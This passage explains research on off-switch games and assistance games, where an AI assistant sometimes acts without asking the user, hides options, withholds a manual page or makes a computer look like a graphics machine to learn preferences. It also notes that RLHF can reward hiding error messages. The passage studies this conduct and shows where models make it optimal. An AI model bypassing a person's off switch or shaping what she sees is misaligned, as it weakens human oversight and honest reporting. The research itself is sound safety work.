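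Designers can answer this by choosing a robot that maximises expected reward, as the off-switch game assumes. That answer is reasonable if they write the robot's decision rule themselves, but weaker for a system whose behaviour comes from training, because perhaps nobody knows which rule it follows.

Neth's other reason applies even to an ideal decision-maker. Harriet might veto a hotel because of a fake review, or a thief with her phone might answer for her. Robbie would then have to weigh the value of an honest answer against the risk of a misleading one, as in the formula 18 − 26p. The theorem still holds, since it covers only people who always choose correctly, but it can't guarantee that a real robot will defer to a real person.

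*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that even a perfectly rational person can't always tell a robot enough if the robot treats her as acting alone, as the literal robot in the block game does.

### When the person can't see everything

So far Harriet has known everything that matters about the hotel, but a robot may have read the small print when she hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens under *partial observability*, when the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. The researchers prove that the best robot will sometimes act without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational and the robot wants exactly what she wants.

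In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has obtained a program to delete the files. It is either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program is worth:

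| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

Not running the program is worth 0. The assistant can run it, shut down, or ask the user and let her decide, but it can't tell her which kind of code it has.

Suppose it always asks. A user with version 1.0 stands to gain 3 or lose 5, so she refuses. A user with version 2.0 stands to gain 5 or lose 1, so she agrees. The average value is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

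Both users have decided sensibly, but when the code is legacy, both are wrong. The user with version 1.0 refuses a program that would have worked, and the user with version 2.0 accepts one that won't. The assistant can't tell which user it has, but asking about legacy code is worth −0.5 on average and running it is worth 1, so it does best by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code, where both users decide correctly. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. If the assistant made every decision itself, the average would be 0.5.

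If either player knows everything the other knows, the problem disappears. An assistant may as well always defer to the user if she sees everything it sees, and never defer if it sees everything she sees. In the original off-switch game, the robot could always leave the decision to the person because she knew everything it knew.

Garber and colleagues found that an assistant may defer less to a user who is better informed. In another version of the game, the user has one of three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When she can see only the first digit of her version number, the best assistant always asks, and the average value is 1. When she can see the whole number, the best assistant asks about one kind of code and runs the other without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. Her extra knowledge makes her decisions about one kind of code much better, but the two of them benefit fully only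 if the assistant handles the other kind alone.

Communication can help, and its direction determines who is in control. If the assistant can tell the user which code it has, she can make every decision and they earn 2, the most possible. They also earn 2 if she can tell the assistant her version number, but then the assistant can make every decision. Although the payoffs are the same, anyone who wants to keep an effective off switch should prefer the first arrangement.

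Partial communication is less predictable. It never lowers the best achievable payoff, but Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the assistant one more possible message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking. In other games, reducing the number of messages the user can send makes the assistant ask less often. Simple rules such as "let them talk more" or "tell the robot less" therefore don't reliably produce more deference.

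A user who knows the assistant asks only about modern code might infer from being asked that the code is modern. But the result doesn't require this inference. In the file example, a user who reads nothing into the question makes the same decisions, and the assistant should still run legacy code without asking.

An assistant that avoids the off switch for the user's benefit can still be a concern because, as Garber and colleagues point out, the payoffs in such a model may not capture everything she cares about. Carey's sign error gives another reason for concern. If the −1 in the table should have been −50, the user would have no chance to stop the assistant, because it runs legacy code without asking. Garber and colleagues don't know how often games like these occur in real life, and they studied only single decisions in which asking carries no penalty.

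### An assistant that hides things

A robot that knows more than the person can also influence her decision by changing what she sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask whether an assistant that shares her goals would ever do so. They call an action *observation-interfering* if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the person more information.

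An assistant that shares the user's goals often has a reason to reveal bad news. Suppose it installs software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a report, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she won't run it. If the assistant turns on error logging, she runs it only when the installation has worked, and the average value over both outcomes is 0.5. By contrast, earlier research found that RLHF can reward a system for hiding error messages.

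In this example, the assistant can show her everything it knows. Emmons and colleagues prove that whenever the assistant has no private information, there is a best pair of policies in which it hides nothing.

The result changes if the assistant has private information but no way to state it. Suppose the user asks her computer to list the available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics chips. There are five, but only two are compatible with her other software, and the assistant knows which two. If she chooses at random from the full list, she picks a compatible version 40 per cent of the time. If the assistant removes the three incompatible versions, she always picks a compatible one, even if she doesn't know the list was changed.

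If the assistant could send her messages freely, it could leave the list alone and tell her which versions to avoid. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the assistant has an unlimited channel to the person, the two can always do as well without interference. They doubt that this removes the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

Whether the shorter list contains less information depends on what the user knows. If she knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions, she can learn from the list both which versions are available and which of them will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies without interference if one judges the assistant's whole policy this way, instead of each action separately. A user who knows the policy can also form accurate probabilities about the world, so they call this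 interference, not deception. But somebody has to tell her the policy, and she has to remember it when she reads the list.

Hiding an option also prevents the user from acting on what only she knows about it. The researchers explored this trade-off with a shopping game in which a product's value is the sum of two numbers, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The user sees one number, and the assistant may see the other. The assistant can hide products before the user chooses. Suppose there are two products and she always picks the better one by her own number. If the assistant hides nothing, she gets 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.17, on average. If it knows the other number for both products and hides the product where that number is lower, she gets 1/2 + 2/3, which is the same. If it knows that number for only one product, hiding one gives her only about 1.13.

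With two products, the assistant gains nothing by hiding one if she never chooses badly. If she sometimes does, hiding a product is worthwhile when the assistant knows both of that product's numbers. When it knows only one of them, hiding the product is worthwhile only if her mistakes would otherwise lose her more than about 0.04 on average. Emmons and colleagues also found in their own experiments that an assistant with more private information has a stronger incentive to interfere.

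An assistant may also interfere to find out what the user wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer uses graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. Both computers have ordinary processors, so her choice reveals only which brand she likes. If the assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, her choice reveals which type she prefers, which the assistant needs to know for later jobs.

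In theory, she could reveal this preference without any trick, by choosing the first computer if she likes graphics machines and the second if she doesn't. But this is another code that the two of them would have to agree on, and she would sometimes have to choose the computer she likes less. If they can send each other messages, she can say what she prefers. Emmons and colleagues prove that free communication in both directions removes the need for hiding and for such codes.

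This example is more troubling than the shorter list because a user who trusts what she sees will believe something false. In the model, that does her no harm as long as later jobs go to the right computers. Many people would object to an assistant that invented a choice to test them, and an assistant that included this objection in θ would have less reason to invent one.

Finally, an assistant may give the user less information because it expects her to make mistakes. Suppose she has to choose between two settings for a command, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. If the assistant shows her the full manual page, she learns which setting is better and by how much. If it shows her only a short summary, she learns which is better but not by how much, so she expects the better setting to be worth 4.

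Suppose she is noisily rational with λ = 1. With the summary, she picks the better setting 98 per cent of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she almost always chooses correctly when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1, so her average is 3.86. Neither she nor the assistant has private information here, so communication could not remove the assistant's incentive to interfere. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every finite level of rationality in this model, there is some game in which the assistant does best by interfering.

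The gain of 0.07 comes entirely from the exponential formula, under which she chooses more carelessly when she knows that little is at stake. A person who looked up which setting was better would choose correctly with either page, and the assistant would have no reason to keep the manual from her. If it withheld the manual anyway because its model of her was wrong, she would not learn how much better one setting was than the other, which she might need to know for her next decision.
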